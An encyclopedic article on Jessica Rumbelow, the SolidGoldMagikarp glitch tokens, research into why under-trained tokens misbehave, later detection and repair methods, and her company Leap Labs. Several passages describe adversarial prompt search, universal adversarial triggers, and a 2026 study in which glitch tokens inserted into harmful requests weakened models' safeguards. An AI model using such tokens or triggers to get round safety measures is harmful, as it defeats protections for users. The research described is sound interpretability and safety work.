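# Jessica Rumbelow: the SolidGoldMagikarp glitch tokens and Leap Labs

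## The search for prompts that uncovered the strange tokens (to February 2023)

Jessica Rumbelow is an AI researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what a trained model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. She is best known for reporting, with Matthew Watkins in February 2023, that certain odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", made OpenAI's GPT language models behave bizarrely. Researchers now call these strings glitch tokens. Later that year she co-founded Leap Laboratories (Leap Labs), an interpretability company.

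Rumbelow worked in medical imaging before she turned to language models. According to Leap Laboratories, it began in 2019, when she was building AI systems for pathology and started to wonder what they had learned from their data. As a research scientist at the University of St Andrews, she applied deep learning to digital pathology, the analysis of scanned tissue slides, while working on a PhD in model-agnostic interpretability, which uses methods that assume little about a model's architecture or type of data. In autumn 2022 she joined MATS (then SERI MATS), a training programme in which newcomers to AI alignment do research under a mentor. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Watkins was also a scholar in the programme.

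At St Andrews, Rumbelow had already studied the question behind the later discovery, which was what a model bases its output on. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021), published when she used the name Jessica Cooper, gives the example of a model that labels a biopsy image malignant, where the label might rest on the shape of the cells or on a smudge on the slide. The paper's method replaces large overlapping patches of the image, one at a time, with their average colour and records how far the model's confidence falls. It then splits only the patches that mattered into smaller ones and repeats the process. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and it ran more than 20 times faster than earlier methods with that property. However, it explains only one image at a time. Finding out what a model has learned in general requires a different kind of tool, and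 Rumbelow set out to build one for language models.

### Tokens, embeddings and logits

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or a few characters, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The blog post *Can we backpropagate a prompt* (2024) gives the example of the string "Lord_Idiot", which becomes four tokens, "Lord", "_", "Id" and "iot", with the index numbers 22438, 62, 7390 and 5151. For each index, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that it uses to represent the token.

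An embedding can be pictured as a point in space. The four in the example begin (0.12, −0.1), (0.01, 0.3), (0.20, 0.7) and (0.11, −0.1). If each embedding had only these two numbers, all four could be plotted on paper. Their centroid, or average position, would be (0.11, 0.2), and the nearest token to it would be "_". Each embedding in the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers, too many to plot, but averages and distances work the same way.

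At its other end the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would come next. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

With only two candidates, scored 2 and 0, the first would get a probability of about 88%.

Models learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, would affect a measure of error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Prompt generation uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

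### Prompt generation

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described the method in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, which they posted to the forum LessWrong on 5 February. They introduced it through feature visualisation, a technique for image classifiers. The technique starts with a random image and uses gradient descent to alter the pixels until the classifier's logit for "goldfish" is as high as possible. With the image network VGG, the result has scales and fins, but it is not a picture of any one goldfish, and nothing like it was in the training data. It shows what the network has learned to classify as goldfish. If the image contained only water, the developer would know that the network detects the places where goldfish usually appear, and would collect better training data. The smudge on the slide was a similar problem, but feature visualisation can reveal such problems in the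 model as a whole.

The same method is hard to apply to text because gradient descent needs small steps and the vocabulary is a list of separate tokens. A program can make a pixel slightly redder, but it can't change the token "Lord" by a small amount. Moving to the next token in the list doesn't help, since neighbours such as 22438 and 22439 need not be related.

Embeddings do allow small steps, since each is a point in continuous space. The difficulty there is that almost all of the space is empty. A search left to itself would settle somewhere between tokens, at a point that raises the target's probability but that nobody could ever type. In a comment on LessWrong Rumbelow described how the method deals with this:

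1. Choose a target output, and start from sensible embeddings, either the centroids of clusters of tokens or points close to the target.
2. Run the frozen model, and use gradient descent to move the input embeddings so that the target becomes more probable.
3. Hold every embedding at length 1 throughout, and add a penalty for its distance from the nearest legal token (that is, a token that really is in the vocabulary).

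Written out, the search minimises roughly

−log p(target | e₁, …, eₙ) + λ Σ d(eᵢ, nearest legal token),

where the e's are the input embeddings, d is distance, and λ sets how hard the penalty pulls. For a target several tokens long the program runs the model once per token and averages the probabilities. Rumbelow had this working, but it took much longer to find good prompts.

The two authors tried the method on GPT-2 models and reported that it reliably found prompts that led to the target. They also ran it repeatedly for the same target from different random starts and counted which tokens recurred in the prompts. The tokens that recurred for " girl" were bad enough that they left readers "to lament the state of the internet". They claimed the method could be used to elicit what a model knows, generate adversarial inputs (ones built to make a model go wrong), and automate the search for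 good prompts.

The adversarial use has the strongest support. A commenter who built a variant took a paragraph of ordinary advice about COVID and let the search change a few tokens. With "Majesty" and "74" inserted, GPT-2 gave " 74" as the next token with a probability above 99.5%. This is a striking attack, but it is less clear what it reveals about the model's knowledge, since an input that maximises a probability may do so through a quirk, and here the search had partly just put the answer in the prompt. The task became much harder when the commenter penalised repetition.

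Readers also questioned how new the method was. One pointed to *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), in which Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short token sequences that force a chosen output whatever text they accompany. Three words, "zoning tapping fiennes", placed before positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other triggers made GPT-2 produce racist text. The search considers only tokens in the vocabulary. At each position, it computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the current embedding e and picks the token e′ that makes (e′ − e) · ∇L smallest, which should lower the loss most if the loss were linear. Wallace and colleagues also tried a form of gradient descent on the embeddings, but found that their token-replacement method converged faster.

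Another reader skimmed the paper and replied that it did not seem to contain tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp". Rumbelow wrote that she had not known of the work. Both readers' points seem fair. Prompt generation was a variation on something that already existed, and researchers have kept working on the same problem. *GPT, But Backwards*, by Skapars, Manino and colleagues, optimises inputs to recover the text that produced a given output. But the strange tokens came from a side question about the space the optimiser searched, not from the optimiser itself.

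### Odd strings near the centre

Prompt generation can only work if nearby points in embedding space have similar meanings. To check this, Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means clustering on the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The algorithm starts with k centroids at random positions, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its tokens, and repeats until little changes. Many clusters grouped related words, and the clusters were much the same from different random starts.

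They then looked for the legal token closest to each centroid. They expected a typical member of the cluster but kept getting the same few strings, which were unrelated to the cluster's subject. Some were control characters, and others were long and unfamiliar, such as " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". Usually the string did not belong to the cluster whose centroid it was closest to.

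They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings and so lay near the origin of the space. Their second guess, that the tokens lay near the centroid of all 50,257 tokens, held for GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. In GPT-J, tokens are on average about 1.00 from this centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from it, the fifth closest of all. This also makes sense of the clustering result. The average of a group of points tends to lie nearer the middle of the whole cloud than the points themselves do, so a token in the middle can be the closest one to many cluster centroids without belonging to any of those clusters. A commenter, justin_dan, told them that this kind of phenomenon is called the hubness effect, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space become near neighbours of many others.

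*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, the technical follow-up (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), reports that the pattern does not hold in every model. The smallest GPT-2 model shows the same pattern as GPT-J, but in the largest, GPT2-xl, the strange tokens tend to lie as *far* from the centroid as possible, and the closest tokens are everyday ones like " It" and " That". So looking near the centroid was a good way to stumble on the strange tokens, but closeness to it cannot be what defines them.

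A web search turned up little about the strings, so the two asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

Other people had also noticed " SolidGoldMagikarp". Users were already sharing it as a curiosity in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread from 2 February. One user had found that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute" while text-davinci-002 gave "disperse", and used such differences to work out which models shared a base. Nobody in the thread said how many such tokens there were.

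### Testing the whole vocabulary

The pair mostly used davinci-instruct-beta for the experiments, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, because ChatGPT had no adjustable settings and was changing from day to day. They wrote twelve versions of one request, all close to "Please can you repeat back the string" followed by the token in quotation marks.

To find every token that failed, they put each of the 50,257 into a prompt of this kind. A pattern-matching script then removed the tokens the model had repeated, ignoring capitals and quotation marks and accepting words spelled out with hyphens. They gave the few thousand that remained to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to repeat each list as accurately as it could, and compared the results with the originals, which left 374 tokens.

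Rumbelow and Watkins classified 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group is less strange and consists mostly of word fragments that rarely appear alone. When asked for "bsite", ChatGPT gave "website", and for "ignty" it gave "sovereignty". The model can produce these fragments within words but tends not to produce them alone. The published list of weird tokens grew to 141 as more candidates were found.

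The authors acknowledged that these counts are rough, calling their search "somewhat ad hoc" and their definition of weirdness fuzzy. Two strings, "aterasu" and " Leilan", appear on both published lists. They also dropped a token as soon as one model repeated it, so they could easily have missed tokens that models fail to repeat only some of the time.

The failures took several forms. The model often gave evasive outputs like "I can't hear you" or "I don't understand". Sometimes it substituted something else, as when ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and davinci-instruct-beta turned "DevOnline" into "dog". Davinci-instruct-beta also answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." In some cases the model confidently spelled out the wrong letters, giving C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L for " strutConnector". One strange token could also cause the model to output another that it would not produce when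 asked for it directly. The authors estimated that about 15% of many thousands of outputs contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without trouble.

Language models produce odd text for many reasons, so a collection of strange outputs proves little alone. Comparisons between similar strings are better evidence. Watkins told Vice, for its article *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, that GPT-3 would have repeated "streamer clot" perfectly; only "StreamerBot" triggered the strange behavior. The comments on the follow-up post contain an even closer comparison. Inside quotation marks, "rawdownload" is a single token, number 30905, and ChatGPT failed on it. Without the marks, a space comes before the word and the tokenizer splits it into " raw" and "download". ChatGPT repeated that version correctly, which shows that the token, not the word,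 caused the failure.

The follow-up also includes figures for older models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Rumbelow and Watkins gave these models a prompt with three examples of a string and its copy, followed by a fourth string to copy.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
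| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-J copied every random string of letters and digits but only a fifth of the anomalous tokens, so looking unfamiliar to a human reader does not explain the failures. GPT2-xl did much better than GPT-J despite being far smaller, and it is also the model whose anomalous tokens lie far from the centre. Rumbelow and Watkins thought the two facts might be connected, but had not tested this.

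Many of these tokens also made the output vary when it should have been fixed. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model should always take the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always give the same output. But when asked to repeat " guiActiveUn" at this setting, davinci-instruct-beta gave "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. The authors guessed that tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were the cause. Such errors normally change nothing, because the top logit is well ahead of the second, but they can decide which token is chosen if the model has no good continuation and several logits are almost level. That would fit the authors' tentative explanation of the whole phenomenon, which was that the models had hardly ever seen these tokens in training.

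### Reception

The post spread quickly. By 9 February a blogger had written *ChatGPT goes wild! Is “SolidGoldMagikarp” the new “42”?* (2023) after seeing the post in a list of links on Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Vice ran its own tests and got "182" for "TheNitromeFan" even without the leading space, while the similar "TheNitroFan" caused no trouble. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment, but the Reddit user behind TheNitromeFan did, and found it "very amusing" that one word could trip up a supposedly near-perfect AI. Futurism then covered the story in Landymore's *Entering These “Unspeakable” Words Breaks ChatGPT*, as did IFLScience in *Entering These Unspeakable Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find*.

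Rumbelow told Vice that she and Watkins wanted to know why models behave unpredictably, especially "when they've been explicitly trained to do otherwise", and how developers could keep strange inputs from leading to something dangerous. Watkins concluded more broadly that people were rushing ahead with a technology they did not understand. The experiments support Rumbelow's point about reliability better than his conclusion. They show that a model can pass every ordinary test and still fail on a short input that no tester would have thought to try, but they provide little evidence about how fast people should develop the technology.

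The comments were mostly warm. One commenter, who offered to help arrange funding, praised the pair for using technical tools to find anomalies inside the model and then tracing how they affected its behaviour. The commenter wrote that people who find new ways for AI to break "should be cherished and cultivated". Another did not understand the fuss and suspected "uninteresting, and perhaps even well-understood effects". Other commenters soon offered a fairly ordinary explanation of the cause, which supported the sceptic on that point, but the company that sold the model had not noticed the effect.

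On 14 February Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to the top of their post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. Watkins wrote that this seemed to have happened overnight. Users could still get very strange behaviour from the GPT-3 models in the playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models. The davinci-instruct-beta model was as glitchy as before. Watkins had already told Vice that a patch of this kind would not fix the underlying problem.

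## Why glitch tokens occur, and what research has found since (2023 to 2026)

In their first post, Rumbelow and Watkins offered "a possible, partial explanation". They believed that OpenAI had built the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3 from scraped web pages, then trained the models on more carefully selected text. Many of the strange strings seemed to come from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs, which the selection may have removed. Such a string would remain in the vocabulary, but the model would get almost no training on it. Later work supports the general idea, but tokens can be undertrained in several ways, and the differences matter for explaining what the tokens do.

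### How a junk string becomes a token

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary starting from single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A program counts every adjacent pair in a large sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The older tokens stay in the vocabulary after each merge. If the sample contains ABC thousands of times but never contains AB followed by anything else, the program creates AB and then ABC. The tokenizer then turns every ABC into the longer token, which leaves AB unused.

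" TheNitrome" is a leftover of this kind. Its index number is 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, so the second merge came straight after the first. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), a LessWrong post, describes close index numbers as a general clue. Index numbers follow the order of the merges, so a fragment that rarely occurs outside a longer string gets a number close to that string's. For example, "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbered 40240, 40241 and 40242. Anyone with the vocabulary list can pick out suspicious tokens this way without running the model.

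Byte-pair encoding counts how often a string occurs, not how many documents contain it, which helps explain why the glitch tokens' sources are so odd. Watkins and Rumbelow traced many of the tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, posted on 14 February 2023. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several others are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where members post ever-larger whole numbers. The token " davidjl" comes from another member, davidjl123. Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023) that this user topped the forum's table with 163,477 posts, and that GPT-4 misread the token as "jndl" or "JDL".

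The shop strings, such as "quickShip" and "isSpecialOrderable", turned up in the HTML of what seemed to be a sales page for a dress. Ten tokens came from the game Kerbal Space Program. " Leilan" and " Mechdragon" came from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The Japanese for "thirty-one" probably did too, because the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins once had its own dungeon in the game, with that word in front of seven names.

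Watkins and Rumbelow expected " practition" to remain unexplained. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* identifies it as a leftover from " practitioner" and " practitioners", which are also tokens. In OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, the fragment occurs only 13 times, mostly in misspellings.

### Why a rare token misbehaves

The most useful account of what happens during training came from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in a comment under the first post. A language model has two lists of vectors. It uses the embeddings to read tokens, and a second list, the output vectors, to score them. If h is the model's final internal state and u(i) is the output vector of token i, then, leaving aside a possible constant, the logit is

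z(i) = h · u(i).

Training treats the two lists very differently. A token's embedding gets a training signal only when the token occurs in the input. If it never occurs, the embedding stays close to its random starting values, and the rest of the model never learns to handle it. The output vectors, by contrast, get a signal at every step. With the standard measure of error L, the slope for each logit is

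∂L/∂z(i) = p(i) − y(i),

where y(i) is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. If a token never comes next, its slope is always positive, so gradient descent always pushes its logit down. The model ends up with a token that is close to noise as an input and strongly suppressed as an output. That would account for both the odd replies and the failure to repeat the string.

GPT-2 shows this suppression. McCormick (2025) notes that the model has a built-in bias for or against every token, with the most negative biases on word fragments and very rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". McCormick learned this from a notebook by Nanda, so it illustrates the account but is not an independent check of it.

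Some models use a single list for both input and output, which is called having tied embeddings. GPT-2 has tied embeddings but GPT-J does not, and Nanda believed that GPT-3 did not either, based on what someone who had worked on it said. In a tied model, a token that never occurs gets no training signal as an input but a strong one as an output, so the output signal determines where its embedding ends up. Nanda therefore thought that the clustering that led to the discovery was an artefact of GPT-2's training and would not carry over to GPT-3.

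The follow-up post by Rumbelow and Watkins allows a partial test, because " TheNitrome" appears in its distance lists for all three models.

| Model | Embeddings | " TheNitrome" to centroid | Mean token to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | 1.54 | 3.39 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | untied | 0.064 | 1.00 |

GPT-J fits Nanda's account well. The 28 tokens nearest its centroid, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", are all between 0.061 and 0.065 away from it, as you would expect if their vectors started as small random numbers and hardly moved. GPT2-xl also fits if pressure on the output side pushed its glitch tokens outwards. But GPT2-small also ties its input and output embeddings, and its glitch tokens lie near the centre, so tying alone can't explain the difference.

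Nanda's comment allows for this to some extent. A model can keep a logit low with a tiny output vector and a large negative bias, or with a large vector that points against some nearly constant part of h. Nanda found rare tokens of both kinds in GPT-2. Perhaps the two GPT-2 models mostly ended up with different solutions, but this is a guess made after the fact. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models might have started from different random values, and proposed looking at copies saved during training.

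Tying doesn't explain the copying test either, in which GPT2-xl repeated about half of the glitch tokens and the other two models only about a fifth. One reader suspected that GPT-J's untied embeddings made copying harder, yet the tied GPT2-small did about as badly. In both of these models the glitch tokens lie near the centre, and there is a geometric reason why that could matter. The LessWrong post *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* argues that many weird tokens are interior points, whose vectors lie inside the cloud formed by the others. Such a vector is a weighted average of other vectors, with weights a(j) that are never negative and add up to 1. It follows that

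h · u(i) = Σ a(j) (h · u(j)) ≤ the largest h · u(j).

At temperature 0, the model should essentially never output an interior token, because some other token scores at least as high whatever the internal state. The post's experiment found tokens that the model never predicted. In a control run with 50,257 random vectors, every vector came out at least 16 times, so chance is very unlikely to explain why those tokens never appeared.

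*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* also describes tokens that no internal state can produce, and adds a milder, "hard-to-speak" kind. When the model's internal state points directly at a hard-to-speak token, a different token scores higher. To produce the hard-to-speak token, the state would have to point slightly to one side of it, which the model has not been trained to do.

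Neither effect explains all the results. The first of these posts says that some weird tokens remain unexplained, and GPT2-small copied a fifth of the glitch tokens it was given. Tokens on the outskirts of the cloud are less likely to be interior points, which may be why GPT2-xl did best. But GPT2-xl is also much larger than GPT2-small, and three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of token position.

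### Rare, or never seen?

Nanda counted 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in OpenWebText. However, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives a source for almost every token on the 2023 list and calls it unlikely that most of them were excluded from the training data. One token, made of 64 alternating "Ã" and "Â" characters, occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always in pages from archive.org. It isn't rare, but the model would have learned from it only how to continue a string of garbled characters.

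GPT-3's word associations suggest that its training data included some of the glitch tokens. A reader of the follow-up post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each token. For " gmaxwell", the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, the list began with cryptocurrency, blockchain and Bitcoin. The model could hardly have linked that token to Bitcoin without training on text that contained it. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it gave "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate", which has nothing to do with the name.

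The same reader also told GPT-3 that the tokens were a coded language and asked how its inventor might describe itself. GPT-3 answered with a speech about "a powerful being" spreading across the universe. It gave a similar speech about a sentient being when the prompt was repeated without the glitch tokens. The grandiose tone came from the question, which is a good reason to be wary of the mythologies that people built around " Leilan" and " petertodd".

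A commenter under the first post objected to the idea of two separate bodies of text, pointing out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 mentions no separate dataset for the vocabulary. If OpenAI built the vocabulary from the training text, the strings must have appeared in it. Both sides may be partly right, since a string repeated across a few monotonous pages can become a token even though the model learns very little from it. Usernames appear alongside numbers in r/counting, which could explain why ChatGPT gave "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and later "406" for " Smartstocks".

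Further training seems to leave what a model has learned about a glitch token mostly unchanged. The pseudonymous researchers janus and jdp used this in EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023). They prompted OpenAI's instruction-following models and its base models (the ones trained only to continue text) with glitch tokens, and matched them by their errors. In an example from *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, the base model code-davinci-002 often gave both "distribute" and "disperse", while each of its presumed descendants kept to one. The method needs no access to the weights, so outsiders could use it to learn something OpenAI had not told them.

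### Finding the tokens from the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins had to prompt a model with every token and sort the failures by hand. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search for models with public weights. Their method looks for the marks that Nanda's account predicts:

1. Set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce, and those that are only part of a character.
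2. If the embeddings are untied, rank the rest by the length of the input embedding. In many models, training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks numbers that get no other signal, so very short embeddings are suspicious.
3. If they are tied, take some tokens known to be unused, average their output vectors, and rank every other token by how closely it points in the same direction.
4. Test the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that any normal token would pass. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

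Land and Bartolo could check their ranking on the open model OLMo v1.7, because its developers could supply each token's count in the training data. The ranking closely followed those counts for both common and rare tokens. When they ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed. They had already found 175 by testing only the top 2% of the ranking.

Across most models, they confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The most informative comparisons are between models that share a vocabulary.

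| Vocabulary | Model | Model's training text | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | close to the tokenizer's | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | further removed | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | further removed | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | the same | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | the same | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 |

This is the best evidence for Rumbelow and Watkins's idea that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. It also helps with the dispute about missing data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so whether it is under-trained depends on the model. Mismatch is not the only factor, though, since Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, even though they share a vocabulary.

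Because StarCoder2's developers published their tokenizer's training data, Land and Bartolo could trace several of its long tokens to a single document, which repeated a mangled "Lorem ipsum" to demonstrate long variable names. They suggest limiting how much one document can add to the count for a token pair.

Land and Bartolo also tried likely glitch tokens on closed models. All of OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Claude 2.1 mishandled some, but the Claude 3 models, which apparently have a different tokenizer, didn't seem to mishandle any. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, according to its entry in the proceedings.

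Others built different detectors. GlitchHunter, by Li and colleagues (2024), finds glitch tokens by their tendency to cluster in embedding space. GlitchMiner, by Wu and colleagues (2026), uses gradients to guide a search through the vocabulary, an approach similar to the prompt generation that Rumbelow and Watkins started with. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed only the output vectors of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without running it, and recovered a Chinese glitch token that users already knew about.

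People can still disagree about how to interpret such weights. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), fi-le found about 936 tokens with very short vectors and concluded that they probably never occurred in training and that weight decay had shrunk them. A reader replied that developers normally exempt embeddings from weight decay. Land and Bartolo found that practice varies. OLMo's developers did not apply weight decay to embeddings in the first version but did in version 1.7.

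New vocabularies have brought new glitch tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes phrases from Chinese advertising, and *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* estimates that about a third of its Chinese tokens are spam. The post's author suggests, as devil's advocate, that this might be deliberate, to keep spam from contaminating other embeddings. In a reply, the writer Gwern guessed that the developers had been careless and never looked at the vocabulary. Gwern's guess seems likelier, given how ordinary the other causes of glitch tokens are. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, reported that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

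### Repairing glitch tokens

By 2026 researchers were working on repairs. In *GlitchPatch*, published in October, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, leaving the model and its tokenizer unchanged. They had first tried deleting the merge that creates each glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure", a normal token built from it. The deletions repaired 41% of the model's glitch tokens but damaged so many normal ones that the total number of glitch tokens rose.

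GlitchPatch instead searches for the best replacement for each glitch token, tests it on several prompts, and stores it in a table. When the token appears in a user's text, the program swaps in the replacement. Normal tokens never change, so the method can't damage them. Across ten models, it repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.73% for the best earlier method, which modifies the model. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens can't be spelled with normal tokens. Developers must also rebuild the table whenever the model changes.

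The repair also tests causes, since it changes how the text is divided into tokens but not the text itself. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests and got unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. With the replacements in place, this fell to 6.1%, so the tokens themselves must have been weakening the models' safeguards.

The paper's glitch token figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 count because the paper used a broader definition. It classed 17.17% of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B as glitch tokens, while Rumbelow and Watkins had found 133 "truly weird" tokens among 50,257, or about 0.3%. Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat a token, spell it, and count its characters, and classed the token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. Language models often struggle with spelling and counting because they process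 whole tokens and not letters. The repetition test was also stricter than in 2023, since the answer had to match exactly, and it had no separate group for "merely confused" fragments.

Results for the Llama 3 family, whose 8B models share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, show how much the definition matters:

| Study and model | What counts as a glitch | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo, Llama 3 8B | probability below 1% in repetition prompts | 556 | 0.4% |
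| Tang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | fails exact repetition | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | fails any of three tests | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The last count is about 40 times the first, although the two models are closely related. So the 2026 percentages are not evidence that glitch tokens have become more common since 2023.

Tang and colleagues also write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They cite a user's report on OpenAI's developer forum of an endless repetition loop, and a LessWrong post titled "Opus 5 glitch text". These are individual reports, and a repetition loop can have other causes. Nobody outside the two companies can run the weight-based tests on these models, because their weights are not public.

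## Leap Labs and the general interpretability engine (2023 to 2024)

Interest in the glitch tokens helped Rumbelow start a company. According to Leap Labs, she secured funding after the discovery and founded the company in 2023 with Jugal Patel, whose background is in finance and operations. She became chief executive and he chief operating officer. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's grant page, *Jessica Rumbelow*, lists a seed grant of $195,000 dated 14 April 2023. She proposed to automate interpretability for many kinds of model and to sell commercial applications that would pay for long-term research. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* lists a further grant of $230,000, made mainly on the advice of an outside technical expert.

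In its launch post, Leap Labs said it was building "a universal interpretability engine". A user would supply a model, ideally with its training data, and get back readable explanations of what the model "knows". The company was for-profit. In the comments, Rumbelow said it would probably sell access to the engine over the internet, perhaps free or subsidised for some researchers. Another option was to publish the code and charge for a hosted version.

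The launch post also set rules for the research. Methods should give consistent results from any random start and assume as little as possible about the model. Every setting should have a theoretical justification, and not be chosen just because it works or, worse, adjusted until the result looks sensible to people.

Leap Labs' first product, the *Leap Interpretability Engine*, covered much less than the company had planned. It was a Python package that worked only on image classifiers. Socket's *leap-ie*, a software listing from late 2024, gives the same restriction for version 0.3.2. For each class, the package generated a prototype, an image showing the features the model had learned to associate with that class. It also reported which other classes shared features with the prototype, called "entanglement", and marked where those features were. Some entanglement is harmless, such as the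 fur shared by cats and dogs, but unexpected entanglement could be a sign of future mistakes.

The package did not follow the rule about settings very well. It had a penalty on fine detail, which Leap Labs told users to raise if the prototypes looked noisy and lower if they looked blurry, "a bit like focussing binoculars". This advice is practical, but it means adjusting a setting until the picture looks right.

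### What Rumbelow wanted interpretability to do

In its launch post, Leap Labs said it wanted to slow progress on general AI systems that might be dangerous by finding failures, publicising them and pushing for caution. It also wanted to speed up progress with narrow scientific systems. A network trained on a huge dataset may pick up patterns that no person has noticed, and interpretability could make them readable.

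The company also expected governments and businesses to start auditing powerful models, if only to prevent bias. It wanted those audits to use its methods and to make models safer. Ultimately, it aimed to have every leading AI lab using a safety-focused interpretability system. This plan assumes that test data is not enough, because a test set can reveal only the failures that its examples trigger. A tool that extracts what a model has learned might help developers find other failures before they release the model.

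Rumbelow had already explained why she wanted methods that work on any model. In *Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability*, which she wrote at MATS, she worried that the first dangerous general AI might have a new architecture on which researchers' existing tools would not work. She was quite uncertain how likely this was, but she guessed that adapting the tools would be hard and thought even a moderate chance of such a shift justified some work on the problem. One commenter replied that researchers should work on architectures roughly in the order they arrive, because aligning each generation gives them more time to align the next.

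In that post, "model-agnostic" meant treating the model as a black box, by changing the input and watching the output. A commenter objected that a method can look inside a model and still work on new architectures. Another gave the example of a classifier that recognises dolphins by blue water when there is any, and by their shape otherwise. Someone who altered parts of one underwater photo would find only the first rule. Leap Labs' main method ended up using the model's gradients, so it isn't a black-box method in Rumbelow's original sense, but it assumes little else about the model.

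She had also argued at MATS that interpretability lacks a ground truth. One method might indicate that a classifier recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, and another that it uses their eyes and tails. The full answer is in the weights, which nobody can read. Rumbelow thought it a very bad idea to trust whichever explanation looked more sensible. She suggested testing methods on models simple enough to understand completely. For instance, if a model only adds up its inputs, the true contribution of each input is its own value, and any method that reports something else is wrong. However, a method that passes on a toy model may still fail on a large one.

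One reader of the launch post feared that the research rules could justify work that looked like safety research but really made AI more capable. Rumbelow agreed that understanding models better might help people improve them, but thought the safety benefit was larger. She expected most improvements to apply to only one model, for example after a finding that it needed more varied data of some kind. That is plausible for debugging a classifier, but an engine meant to work on any model could also reveal a weakness that many models share.

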